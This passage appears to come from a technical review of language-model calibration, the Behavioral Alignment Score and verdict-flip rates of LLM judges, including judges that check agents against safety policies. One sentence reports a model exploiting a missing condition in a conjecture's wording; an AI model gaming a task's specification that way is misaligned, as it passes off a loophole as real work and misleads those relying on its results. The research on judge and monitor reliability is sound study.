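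An audit removed 13 conjectures. Eight had been solved before the model gave its probabilities, three had no clear true-or-false statement, and the wording of two left out a condition, an omission the model had exploited. The mean stated probability for the remaining 87 was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model found nine. The researchers had these proofs checked in Lean, a program that verifies formal mathematics, although some of the formal versions assume certain geometric facts.

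| Stated probability | Conjectures | Mean stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The stated probabilities had a Brier score of 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 from stating 0.5 every time or the 0.093 from always stating the actual success rate of 10.3%.

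The stated probabilities had some value as a ranking, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures rated at 0.75 or above (24%) and five of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician with time for only 17 attempts would do better starting at the top of the list than choosing at random, but should expect about four solutions rather than the 13 or more that the probabilities imply.

With only nine successes, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.10 by a standard approximation, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.91. The real uncertainty is larger because the solutions were not independent. One argument settled two linked conjectures, and another settled three.

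The selection of problems also inflates the gap. The model chose conjectures that it rated at 50% or more, which over-represents problems whose chances it overestimated. The study therefore provides little evidence about the model's forecasts for problems that somebody else picks, and none about stated probabilities below 0.5.

### Confidence in its own responses

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. Most chat systems divide a conversation into messages from the user and messages from the assistant, which is the model's role. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, placed the same answer in either the assistant's message or the user's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct.

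The researchers tested six open-weight models, from 4 to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The models gave higher confidence to answers in the assistant's message on all three measures. The average increase was 15.8 percentage points when the researchers read the probability of "true" from the tokens, 18.1 when the model wrote a percentage, and 26.8 when it picked one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The increase varied greatly between models. For written percentages, it was 1.5 points in the larger Llama model and 35.4 in the larger Qwen model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed increases of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points on the three measures, in the same order.

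The direction is informative. A model that tended to flatter users would rate their answers more highly, and these models did the opposite.

For each question, the researchers presented all four options in turn as the model's own answer, so at least three of the four were wrong. The results therefore do not show how confident the models were in answers they had chosen themselves. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was between 198% and 315% when the answers were in the assistant's message, and between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's. The models again overpredicted "this answer is correct", though less when the answer was in the user's message.

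Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend that move as a low-effort correction. It also improved calibration on arithmetic problems, questions about common misconceptions and MMLU questions without listed options. But it works by lowering confidence, so it could worsen calibration on easy questions where a model is already too cautious. The result also suggests that the HaluEval prompt may have raised the models' ratings reported above, because it told them that the supplied answer was their own earlier one.

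### Overpredicting students' success

Tutoring software provides a clearer case of overprediction, because the model is predicting someone else's performance. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) used records of ten students thinking aloud as they solved chemistry problems. At each of 630 steps, GPT-4.1 stated the probability that the student would get the step right.

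The students succeeded on about 36% of the steps. With only the student's previous remark in the prompt, the mean stated probability of success was 0.688, which is 0.325 too high. Adding the problem statement, earlier inputs and the tutor's feedback raised it to 0.832, or 0.468 too high. The extra context improved the ranking only slightly, from an AUROC of 0.528 to 0.572. Both values are close to the 0.5 expected from chance, so unlike in the conjecture study, correcting the overconfidence would still leave probabilities that hardly separate successes from failures.

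Borchers and colleagues call the model overconfident, but whether its probabilities are too high or too low depends on how the event is worded. If the model had stated the probability that the student would fail, the same judgments would have been too low by the same amount. Its confidence in its verdicts and the accuracy of those verdicts would not have changed.

GPT-4.1 was less overconfident when it answered only "correct" or "incorrect" than when it gave probabilities. With the short prompt, it predicted success on 42% of steps when giving verdicts, six points above the actual rate, compared with 33 points above when giving probabilities. For WizardLM-2, a smaller open model, the excess rose from 45 points with probabilities to 52 with verdicts. A tutor program that relied on either model's probabilities would tend to withdraw help too early.

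### When an inflated 0.95 changes an action

Overconfidence costs something only when it changes what somebody does. Suppose a model states 0.95 for answers that are right 80% of the time, and software uses an answer only if the stated probability reaches the decision threshold t. Let a correct answer be worth 1, an unused answer 0, and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), the same weight as in net benefit. If the actual probability is p, using the answer has an expected value of

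p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

| Threshold | Use the answer at the stated 0.95? | Use it at the actual 0.8? | Expected value of using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Yes | Yes | +0.60 |
| 0.75 | Yes | Yes | +0.20 |
| 0.85 | Yes | No | −0.33 |
| 0.9 | Yes | No | −1.00 |
| 0.94 | Yes | No | −2.33 |
| 0.97 | No | No | −5.67 |

Reporting 0.95 instead of 0.8 changes the software's action only if the threshold lies between those numbers. The software would accept the answer either way at a threshold of 0.5, and reject it either way at 0.97. Within that range, the loss grows with the threshold, because people set higher thresholds where mistakes are more serious. The clinic's claim checker has a threshold of 0.9, so an unsupported claim reaches the reader if the model gives it 0.95, but not if the model gives it 0.8.

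### The Behavioral Alignment Score

A benchmark cannot know which threshold each user will choose. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, therefore average the value of the resulting decisions over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Software with threshold t uses an answer if its stated confidence s is at least t, so each answer contributes an integral from 0 to s:

- a correct answer scores s
- a wrong answer scores s + ln(1 − s)

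The Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) is the mean score over all answers. Its maximum is 1, and a system that never answers scores 0. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.19 at a confidence of 0.5, 1.40 at 0.9 and 3.62 at 0.99, and it grows without limit as confidence approaches 1.

If an answer is right with probability p and the model states probability s, the expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s), which is highest when the model states the true probability, s = p. In the example above, where p = 0.8, stating 0.8 gives an average score of 0.48, stating 0.95 gives 0.35, and stating 0.999 gives −0.38, which is worse than never answering.

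Two models can have the same overconfidence and the same ECE but very different BAS values. In a constructed example, model A answers 100 questions with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 80 right. Model B also gets 80 right, but states a confidence of 0.8 for 50 answers and 0.9999 for the other 50, with 40 right in each half. Both models are overconfident by ten points and have an ECE of 0.10. Model A has a BAS of 0.44, while model B's is −0.18 because it gave ten wrong answers with a confidence of 0.9999.

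Wu and colleagues found a real pair like this among twelve models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.3 and Mistral's medium-sized model were both right about 20% of the time, had ECEs of 68.1% and 68.8%, and ranked their answers about equally well. But Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral −1.26, because Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 100%. All twelve models scored below 0 on SimpleQA and above 0 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions on which they were right 75% to 92% of the time. This is what the hard-easy effect would predict.

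Very negative scores, like calibration slopes, depend partly on clipping. Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 0.9999, so a wrong answer given with 100% confidence receives a penalty of 8.2. A cap of 0.999999 would raise the penalty to 12.8.

Correcting the probabilities removed most of the harm on SimpleQA. After isotonic regression on 1,000 other questions, Llama's ECE fell from 68.1% to 1.5% and its BAS rose from −2.97 to 0.024. This is only slightly better than the 0.020 it would score by stating its overall accuracy, 19%, for every answer. The corrected probabilities are no longer misleading, but they seldom give a careful user a reason to accept an answer. Asking Llama for three candidate answers with a probability for each, and keeping the most likely, raised its BAS to −0.25 without using any outcome data.

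Averaging equally over all thresholds gives half the weight to those below 0.5, where the penalty for a wrong answer is smaller than the reward for a right one. Few hospitals would weigh errors that way. Wu and colleagues propose versions of the score that give more weight to high thresholds. Under the most cautious version, GPT-4o's score on a set of competition mathematics problems dropped from −5.06 to −13.61. A user who knows the threshold in advance can calculate the value of decisions at that threshold alone.

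The penalty for confident errors also dominates the scores of agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), standard ways of obtaining confidence, such as asking the agent for it or sampling several runs, produced large negative scores because they assigned near-certain confidence to failed runs.

BAS assumes that the stated confidence is compared with the threshold, but a model deciding for itself may not make that comparison. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers until the best policy was to decline most questions, but the models still answered almost all of them. Developers who want a model to abstain at low confidence therefore need to apply the threshold in software.

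## Verdict-flip rate: definition, repeat noise and warranted flips

Unlike the calibration slope and overconfidence, the verdict-flip rate needs no outcomes, because it compares a model's verdicts with each other. An analyst prepares two versions of the input for each of n items and counts the items whose verdicts differ:

flip rate = (number of items where v ≠ v′) / n

The verdict-flip rate is the share of claims for which v, the verdict on the first version of the input, differs from v′, the verdict on the second. In a constructed example, a model checks 200 claims against a clinic's minutes, then checks the same claims against a reworded copy of the minutes. If 24 verdicts change, the flip rate is 12%.

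A verdict can stay the same and be wrong both times. A model that always answers "supported" has a flip rate of 0 on any pair of inputs.

### Precedents in machine learning and medicine

Machine-learning researchers use a similar measure called prediction churn, the share of examples on which two models disagree. With churn, the input stays the same and the model changes, for instance through retraining. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of two classifiers that are right 90% and 91% of the time. Their churn is 1% if the second is right wherever the first is, but 19% if they never make a mistake on the same example.

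*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that churn can't exceed the sum of the two models' error rates, and notes that two inaccurate models can still agree on every example. Accuracy therefore limits churn but doesn't determine it. The same is true of a single model given two versions of an input, so its accuracy can stay almost constant while many verdicts flip in opposite directions.

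Churn can occur even when the developer changes nothing on purpose. *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021) attributes disagreements between retrainings of the same model to random starting values and the random grouping of training examples.

Riley and Collins (2023) warned in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* that models built on small datasets often give unstable risk estimates for individual patients. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) retrained each of their models 100 times and calculated how often two retrained versions put a patient's risk on opposite sides of a treatment threshold. For neural networks, changing only the random seed could alter individual risk estimates about as much as drawing a new training sample,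 even though overall accuracy barely changed.

### Choices that change the rate

Missing verdicts can greatly change the flip rate. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) studied models that judge whether an AI agent's actions comply with a written safety policy, comparing their verdicts before and after the policy was reworded without changing its content. Gemini 3 Flash produced 582 usable pairs, but in another 153 its reply to the reworded policy was unreadable. After subtracting random variation, the flip rate was 7.6% without the unreadable replies and 26.6% with them counted as flips. The paper reports both figures, which is sensible because an unreadable reply is not a changed verdict but still leaves the user without one.

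The definition of a flip also needs a rule for ties. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight models that, like Jev, return probabilities without writing text. The models chose the better of two answers, A or B. Three of them always returned A when the probabilities were equal, so the researchers dropped 50/50 results to avoid mistaking ties for a preference for the first answer. Dropping them hides some real effects, because a change in the input can push a verdict to exactly 50/50. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, let judging models declare a tie and counted a move from a win to a tie as a full flip.

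When software derives the verdict from a stated probability, the decision threshold determines which changes in probability flip the verdict. A move from 0.85 to 0.93 flips it at a threshold of 0.9 but not at 0.5.

An analyst can also compare either single runs or majority verdicts over several runs. Majority verdicts vary less, but they describe a system that sends each question several times. If software will call the model only once, the single-run flip rate is the relevant one. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, sent each of 29 comparisons to two models 50 times. On average, the majority took 11 runs to match the 50-run majority with 95% probability, and 15 for the most variable comparisons.

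Some researchers count only flips from right to wrong. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg, 2023) defines churn as errors on examples that the previous model got right, because such errors erode users' trust. This definition requires known outcomes. If 14 of the 24 flips in the example above go from right to wrong and 10 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only two percentage points, although 12% of the verdicts changed.

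The direction of flips can matter even when outcomes are unknown. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a passage supported a stereotype-related conclusion about one of two people or about neither, then added typos and informal spelling. They separated flips from "neither" to a named person from flips in the other direction. If flips to a named person are more common, typos and informal spelling make a collection of texts look more biased, which a single flip rate would not reveal.

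### When a verdict should flip

Whether a flip is a mistake depends on what changed in the input.

| Change | Clinic example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| No new evidence | Rewording the minutes | No verdict flips |
| Some new evidence | Adding an ambiguous remark about staffing | Some verdicts flip |
| Reversal of the truth | Adding a page that contradicts the claim | Every correct verdict flips |

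It can be hard to ensure that a change carries no evidence. Weng and colleagues asked three annotators to compare the original and reworded policies on six points, including their scope and exceptions, and accepted a rewrite only if all three judged it equivalent on every point. They concede that moving the exceptions to the front of a policy may still change which obligation stands out.

Lukassen and colleagues used answers that GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten in an emotional tone. The original answers differed in clarity and coherence, and the new tone may have affected those qualities too, so some of the resulting flips may have been justified. When a test swaps the order of two answers, the analyst must track the answers rather than their labels, because a model that chooses A before the swap and B afterwards has chosen the same answer both times.

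If the change adds some evidence, the correct number of flips depends on how close each claim was to the threshold, but their direction may be known in advance. Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. This changes the standard rather than the evidence, but here too a sensible judge should change verdicts only from "unsafe" to "safe". Across five models, 515 of 516 flips went in that direction. The models were evidently responding to the policy, although direction alone cannot show whether the right number of verdicts changed.

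Lukassen and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to replace the reasoning in the better answer of each pair with nonsense, making the other answer the better one. They measured failure as the share of verdicts that stayed the same, minus the repeat flip rate. This assumes that the first verdict was right. If a model had originally chosen the worse answer in 14 of 100 pairs, a perfect response to the nonsense would flip only the other 86 verdicts, and the remaining 14 would wrongly count as failures. The effect is small here because 14 of the 15 models tested chose the better original answer at least 92% of the time on these questions.

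Tests that add no new evidence need to be paired with tests in which the verdict should change because, as Weng and colleagues point out, a judge that ignored the policy would pass every rewording test.

### Repeat noise

Verdicts can flip when the same input is sent again, even at a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely token. Ayyagari found changes at temperature zero in four models on a cloud service. He suspects the cause is small rounding differences that depend on how the provider groups requests, but he did not test this. Some replies may have come from a cache of earlier results, in which case the true variation is larger than he measured.

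Suppose an item gets "yes" with probability q on each run, independently of the other runs. Two runs differ if the first is "yes" and the second "no", or the other way round:

repeat flip rate = q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

The rate is 18% if q is 0.9 and peaks at 50% if q is 0.5. With several runs, an analyst can estimate it as the share of all pairs of runs that disagree. Ten runs make 45 pairs, so nine "yes" verdicts and one "no" give 9 disagreements out of 45, or 20%.

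Yagubyan uses "flip rate" for the share of runs that differ from the majority verdict. By this definition, the same ten runs have a flip rate of 10%, half the pairwise rate. His highest value, 56%, exceeds the 50% maximum for two outcomes because he counted ties as a third. The most common outcome on that question occurred in 22 of 50 runs. Flip rates from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same definition.

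The average repeat flip rate also doesn't show whether flips are concentrated in a few prompts or spread evenly. In Ayyagari's first pilot, the model judged 50 prompts ten times each, and the average repeat flip rate was 6.4%. It gave the same verdict every time on 40 of the prompts, while on the other 10 its verdicts differed in 32% of pairs. A model with a 97% chance of giving its usual verdict on every prompt would have almost the same average. Asking again about only the uncertain prompts would help the model in the pilot but not this second model, which is equally consistent on every prompt.

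Ayyagari therefore reports the share of items whose verdict ever changes between runs and the average flip rate among those items. That share rises with the number of runs, because a rare verdict is more likely to appear at least once. It can be compared only between models run the same number of times.

### The excess flip rate

The excess flip rate is the verdict-flip rate minus the repeat flip rate. Subtracting the repeat flip rate can reverse a comparison between models. In Weng and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4-mini changed about 7.9% of its verdicts after equivalent rewrites, compared with about 4.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But their repeat flip rates were 6.8% and 0.7%, so the excess was 1.1 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini and 3.6 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

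There is no repeat noise to subtract if a model always gives the same verdict on the same input. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four small open models gave the same verdicts when rerun on 100 pairs of answers, so every flip after the two answers swapped places was due to the swap. Ryu and colleagues switched off random sampling for the three models they ran themselves. They argue that comparing a model with its own verdict on the clean text removes the effect of its usual inconsistency, but this is true only if that verdict is repeatable. Their fourth model, GPT-5.4, ran on OpenAI's servers, so some of its flips may be repeat noise.

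Repeat noise also affects how researchers classify flips. Weng and colleagues call a flip unreasonable if it follows an equivalent rewrite of the policy and human annotators agreed about the case. They classify 31% of GPT-5.6 Sol's flips as unreasonable and treat them as evidence that the model is sensitive to wording. But equivalent rewrites flipped its verdicts no more often than resending the same prompt did, so many of these flips could have been random.

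The flip rate and the repeat-noise rate must come from the same kind of comparison. Weng and colleagues use the majority of three runs as each item's reference verdict, but measure repeat noise between single runs. A single run differs from a majority less often than from another single run (26% against 32% if q is 0.8). If the wording had no effect, comparing the rewrites with the majority would therefore give such items an excess of about −6 points, which could hide a small real effect.

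### Testing whether an excess is real

In the constructed clinic example, suppose that rewording the minutes flips 24 of the 200 verdicts and resending the original minutes flips 10. Four verdicts flip both times, so 20 flip only after the rewording and 6 only after the resending. The rewording therefore produces an excess of 14 flips out of 200, or 7 percentage points.

If rewording has no effect, it is just another repetition, and each of those 26 flips was equally likely to occur in either run. The probability that 26 coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 20 to 6 is about 0.9%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

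Lukassen and colleagues use a more general version, a permutation test within items. For an item with k altered prompts, the program randomly chooses which of the k + 1 new verdicts to treat as the repetition. It does this for every item, recalculates the excess, and repeats both steps 10,000 times. The p-value is essentially the share of shuffles in which the excess is at least as far from 0 as the observed one. Because verdicts never move between items, differences in difficulty between items cannot create a false effect.

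A large study can detect an excess too small to matter, so they call a model biased on a test only if the lower end of the 95% interval for its excess is above 5 percentage points.

### Why the excess can miss an effect

With only two possible verdicts, a random flip can undo a flip that the new input caused. Suppose the new input flips a verdict with probability c, and chance independently flips it with probability r. The verdict ends up different only if exactly one of these happens:

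flip rate = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)r

Subtracting the repeat flip rate r from the observed flip rate leaves c(1 − 2r), where c is the true effect. In Lukassen and colleagues' example, c is 20%, r is 10% and the observed flip rate is 26%. Subtracting r gives 16%, which is four points below the true effect. The shortfall is larger if both kinds of flip tend to affect the same uncertain items.

Dividing the excess by 1 − 2r would restore the missing four points. Lukassen and colleagues rejected this correction because it assumes independence and magnifies the sampling error for the least consistent models. They conclude that if random flips are equally common with both inputs, the excess can understate an effect but not overstate it.

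That condition can fail, because new input may make a verdict more or less consistent. Let the probability of "yes" change from q to q′. The two versions then disagree with probability q(1 − q′) + q′(1 − q), and subtracting 2q(1 − q) gives

excess = (q − q′)(2q − 1)

If q is 0.5 under the original wording, the excess is 0 even if the new wording makes "yes" certain. If q rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the excess is −0.08, because the new wording makes the usual verdict more common. If q falls from 1 to 0.6, the excess is 0.4 even though most runs still say "yes".

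Resending both versions avoids the first two problems. Subtracting the average of their repeat flip rates from the flip rate between them leaves (q − q′)², which is 0 only if the probability of "yes" is the same for both. To find out whether the usual verdict changed, an analyst should compare majority verdicts.

### Margins

The margin in log-odds is the log-odds of the stated probability minus the log-odds of the decision threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the second term is 0, so a claim at 0.55 has a margin of 0.20 and a claim at 0.9 has a margin of 2.20. A change to the input flips the verdict if it shifts the log-odds toward the threshold by more than the size of the margin. A log-odds shift of −0.5 flips the verdict at 0.55 but not the one at 0.9.

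Raising the threshold changes which claims' verdicts flip easily. At the clinic's threshold of 0.9, a claim at 0.92 has a margin of only 0.25, while a claim at 0.5 has a margin of −2.20, so its verdict is much less likely to flip.

Repeat noise fits the same description. If the log-odds vary from run to run around a long-run margin m, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of s, a single run falls on the wrong side of the threshold with probability

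Φ(−|m|/s)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. "Wrong" here means different from the model's usual verdict. The table uses a threshold of 0.5 and s = 0.5. Its last column applies 2q(1 − q) to the probability in the column before it.

| Typical stated probability | Margin | Run on the wrong side | Repeat flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 34% | 45% |
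| 0.6 | 0.41 | 21% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 5% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Random variation that makes a verdict nearly random when the estimated probability is close to the threshold will rarely change the verdict when the estimate is far from it. Miller and Blume found a similar pattern in medical models, where a patient's estimated risk could vary widely without changing the treatment decision if it stayed far from the threshold.

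Margins predict flips imperfectly because an input change does not shift every item by the same amount. Lukassen and colleagues found that flips were far more common among narrow decisions in most tests, but rewriting an answer in an emotional tone also reversed confident verdicts. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, using the margin to predict which verdicts would change after a swap gave an AUROC of only 0.577 for one small Qwen model and 0.657 for another. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations reached 0.640 and 0.762, so the activations contained information about which verdicts would flip that the stated probability did not.

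A direct test may predict flips better than the margin does. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) found that, on all eight chemistry datasets, training one extra model and looking for disagreements was a better way to predict which predictions would change after retraining than using a single model's uncertainty. For a language model, the equivalent would be to try a second wording.

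Disagreement among people is also an unreliable substitute for the margin. Half of the cases that Weng and colleagues drew from one benchmark were ambiguous according to its human labels, compared with about 10% of the full benchmark. For three of the four main models, the excess flip rate on clear cases alone was within half a percentage point of the excess on the whole sample, so including more ambiguous cases did little to inflate it.

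### Warranted flips

A flip is warranted if correctly updating on the new evidence would also produce it. Suppose someone adds a remark to the clinic's minutes, and the remark is half as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. The remark's Bayes factor is 1/2, so a correct update halves the odds that the claim is true.

| Probability before | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after | Verdict |
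|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.22 | 0.61 | 0.38 | Flips |
| 0.90 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.82 | Stays |

A flawless judge with half its claims at each of these probabilities would flip 50% of its verdicts. If all its claims were at 0.90, it would flip none. A judge that ignored the remark would also flip none, so a flip rate of 0 can come from either judge.

Halving the odds lowers the log-odds by 0.69. At a threshold of 0.5, this flips only the "true" verdicts with a stated probability between 1/2 and 2/3. More generally, evidence with a Bayes factor of K against a claim flips "true" verdicts with a stated probability between 0.5 and 1/(1 + K). A remark with a Bayes factor of 1/10 would flip "true" verdicts with stated probabilities up to 0.91, including both groups in the table.

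Even flips from right to wrong can be warranted. After the remark, the claims that started at 0.55 have a probability of 0.38, so 38 of every 100 are true. The flawless judge now calls all of them false, which turns 38 right verdicts into wrong ones and 62 wrong verdicts into right ones. Counting only the 38 new errors would penalise the judge for a change that improved its accuracy from 38% to 62%.

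A raw flip rate cannot be interpreted without knowing how far the initial probabilities were from 1/2. If one model flips 30% of its verdicts after the remark and another flips 10%, the first may have changed its probabilities too much, or it may have started with three times as many claims between 1/2 and 2/3. An analyst can separate these explanations by reporting the flip rate, the repeat flip rate and the number of claims for each range of initial probability. If the initial probabilities are calibrated and the Bayes factor is known, the verdicts on claims that started between 1/2 and 2/3 should have changed.

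## How often model verdicts flip

Published flip rates range from about one verdict in 800 to nearly all verdicts. The rate depends partly on the model, but also on what the researchers changed, what they counted as a flip, and whether the change gave the model a reason to reconsider.

### Sending the same input again

Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini choose the better of two answers in 29 comparisons, 50 times each, at a sampling temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of runs disagreed with the majority verdict. The median rate was 4% for one model and 6% for the other, but each model had rates above 20% on eight of the 29 comparisons. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so flips should be less common when one answer is clearly better.

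This rate counts departures from the majority verdict, so it understates how often two runs disagree. If a few comparisons were close to coin tosses and the rest never varied, about 14% of run pairs would disagree. If every comparison varied equally, about 24% would.

Yagubyan describes the runs as identical, but he shuffled the order of the two answers between runs. A model that always chose the first answer would then appear to reverse its verdict about half the time. GPT-4o-mini may have favored the first answer, since "A" won the majority in 21 of its 29 comparisons. But the paper uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for the one GPT-4o-mini had written, so the model may instead have favored its own writing. Either way, the 13.6% can include order effects as well as random variation between runs.

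At temperature zero, the average flip rate over ten runs fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Taking a majority vote also helps, but for the most variable comparisons it helps less than the paper's abstract suggests. In the detailed results for those comparisons, the majority of 15 runs has only a 90% probability of matching the 50-run majority, and even 50 runs are too few to reach 95%.

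Ayyagari's main experiment is a cleaner test of repeat noise because he kept the answers in the same order and set the temperature to zero. He took ten models' answers to the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, a benchmark of user requests, and had judging models compare each answer with a fixed reference answer. Each judge made all 5,000 comparisons ten times.

| Judge | Run pairs that disagree | Comparisons that ever waver | Disagreement among those that waver |
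|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.4% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | 9.0% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 12.5% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 13.7% | 38% |

The first column of percentages is the product of the other two, so dividing it by the last column gives the share of wavering comparisons for the Claude models. This share differs greatly between judges, but the disagreement rate within wavering comparisons differs little. With ten runs, a split of eight to two gives a disagreement rate of 36%, and seven to three gives 47%. Most wavering comparisons were therefore unsettled, rather than stable with an occasional odd result. On AlpacaEval 2, a similar benchmark with 805 prompts, Sonnet 4.5's flip rate rose to 9.7%, the highest in the study's head-to-head comparisons.

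A lower flip rate does not guarantee a more stable ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped 4.9% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard but produced the same top five models in all ten runs. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable, yet its top five differed in at least 36% of run pairs because two models were nearly tied for fifth place. The choice of prompts creates more uncertainty than the variation between repeated runs. With Gemini as the judge, six of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small to trust, and Ayyagari estimates that six would still be too small if its verdicts never flipped.

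Flip rates also depend on the type of question. Lukassen and colleagues sent each of 972 comparisons twice to five language-model judges from 2026. On 439 general user requests, the repeat flip rate ranged from 1.8% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 9.3% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Qwen3.8-27B changed 8.9% of its verdicts even at temperature zero. On 533 maths and science questions, where the better answer was usually easier to recognise, none of the five judges changed more than 2.6% of its verdicts.

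### Cues that should not matter

Lukassen and colleagues measured how often irrelevant cues flip verdicts. They tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted option without writing any text, and seven ordinary language models, two from 2024 and five from 2026. Each model had to choose between a better and a worse answer, with instructions to ignore the answers' order and length and the assistants' names.

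Each judge received 13,251 altered prompts once and the original prompts twice, the second time to measure the repeat flip rate. The better answer came first in half of the originals, so a judge could not appear accurate just by favoring one position. The table gives the lowest and highest excess among the models in each group, in flips per 100 verdicts.

| Cue | Typed decision models | Language models from 2026 |
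|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone in either answer | 24 to 39 | 29 to 38 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 8 to 38 | 26 to 35 |
| Invented citation on the worse answer | 8 to 18 | 9 to 32 |
| Claim that 60% to 90% of people prefer the worse answer | 3 to 27 | 1 to 6 |
| Answers in swapped order | 8 to 24 | 1 to 6 |
| Worse answer credited to a stronger model | 2 to 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Padding in the better answer | 2 to 14 | 10 to 19 |
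| Padding in the worse answer | 0 to 10 | 0 to 3 |
| Note about what one assistant likes to eat | 1 to 6 | 1 to 7 |
| Note about one assistant's identity, such as "Black" or "Female" | 2 to 9 | 0 to 2 |
| Note that one assistant is a software engineer | 2 to 5 | −1 to 2 |

Emotional tone had the largest effect overall. Jev chose the better answer 73 percentage points less often when that answer was rewritten in an emotional tone, but its choices barely changed when the worse answer was rewritten. Jev's excess of 37 averages these two cases, so it understates the effect of rewriting the better answer. For a typical typed decision model, an emotional rewrite of the better answer cut accuracy from 99% to 42%.

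The effect of an invented citation on accuracy depends on which answer it is added to. The judges tended to mark down an answer with an invented source, so adding one to the worse answer raised the typical typed decision model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, while adding one to the better answer lowered it to 41%. A benchmark that added citations only to worse answers would make this behaviour look like an improvement. It is also debatable whether these flips are mistakes, because distrusting an answer with an implausible source may be sensible. In one invented quotation, Nelson Mandela explains in 1994 that the last step of a process is a bird leaving its nest.

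The order of the answers had little effect on the judges from 2026, but it produced an excess of 21 in GPT-4o and 37 in GPT-3.5 Turbo. All eight typed decision models still responded to it. They also tended to respond more to a claimed majority. Qwen3.8-27B had an excess of 6 on that test, while Perplexity Decider and Clef, two typed decision models built from it, had excesses of 26 and 27. The retraining may have caused the difference, but the typed models also received a different form of request and wrote no explanation before deciding. The experiment cannot separate these possible causes.

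A user who objects to an answer without giving a reason puts pressure on the model, much as a claim that most people disagree does. If the model then changes its verdict, it is responding to that pressure rather than to evidence.

The software engineer note is a neutral control. The median typed decision model had an excess of 3 with the identity notes and 4 with the control, so the flips probably came from adding a note of any kind. Without the control, a researcher could easily have mistaken the flips for prejudice. The finding doesn't show that the models treat people fairly, because a label attached to an AI assistant is very different from a real applicant's name or dialect.

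Subtracting repeat noise also changes how the two groups compare. The median typed decision model has a lower raw flip rate than the median language model from 2026 in eight of the eleven tests above, but after subtraction its rate is lower in only three. Six of the eight typed decision models almost never changed a verdict on repetition, so nearly all their flips came from the cues.

### Rewording the instructions

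Typed decision models accept the same text in different layouts, for example with the question and each answer in separate fields. Switching to separate fields changed 0.8% of Jev's verdicts and 10.4% of Solar Decide's. These rates are not adjusted for repeat noise, meaning verdicts that change when an identical request is resent. Resending changed about 5% of Solar Decide's verdicts, so repeat noise could account for roughly half of its flips.

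Yagubyan tested a second judging prompt on ten of his comparisons, with 20 runs per model. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Majorities of 20 runs are fairly stable, so chance would explain only one or two of these changes. But the second prompt also told the models to work step by step, which may have changed how they reached a verdict as well as how they read the task.

Weng and colleagues' equivalent rewrites of a safety policy had far smaller effects than emotional tone did. Even Gemini 3 Flash had an excess of only 7.6 points, perhaps because rewriting the policy doesn't change the case being judged.

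### Which verdicts flip

Low-confidence verdicts flip much more often than high-confidence ones. Lukassen and colleagues grouped the typed decision models' verdicts by the probability of the chosen answer before the change. When that probability was below 0.6, 30% of verdicts flipped, compared with 3% when it was above 0.9. These raw rates pool all the cue tests except those for emotional tone and citations on the better answer.

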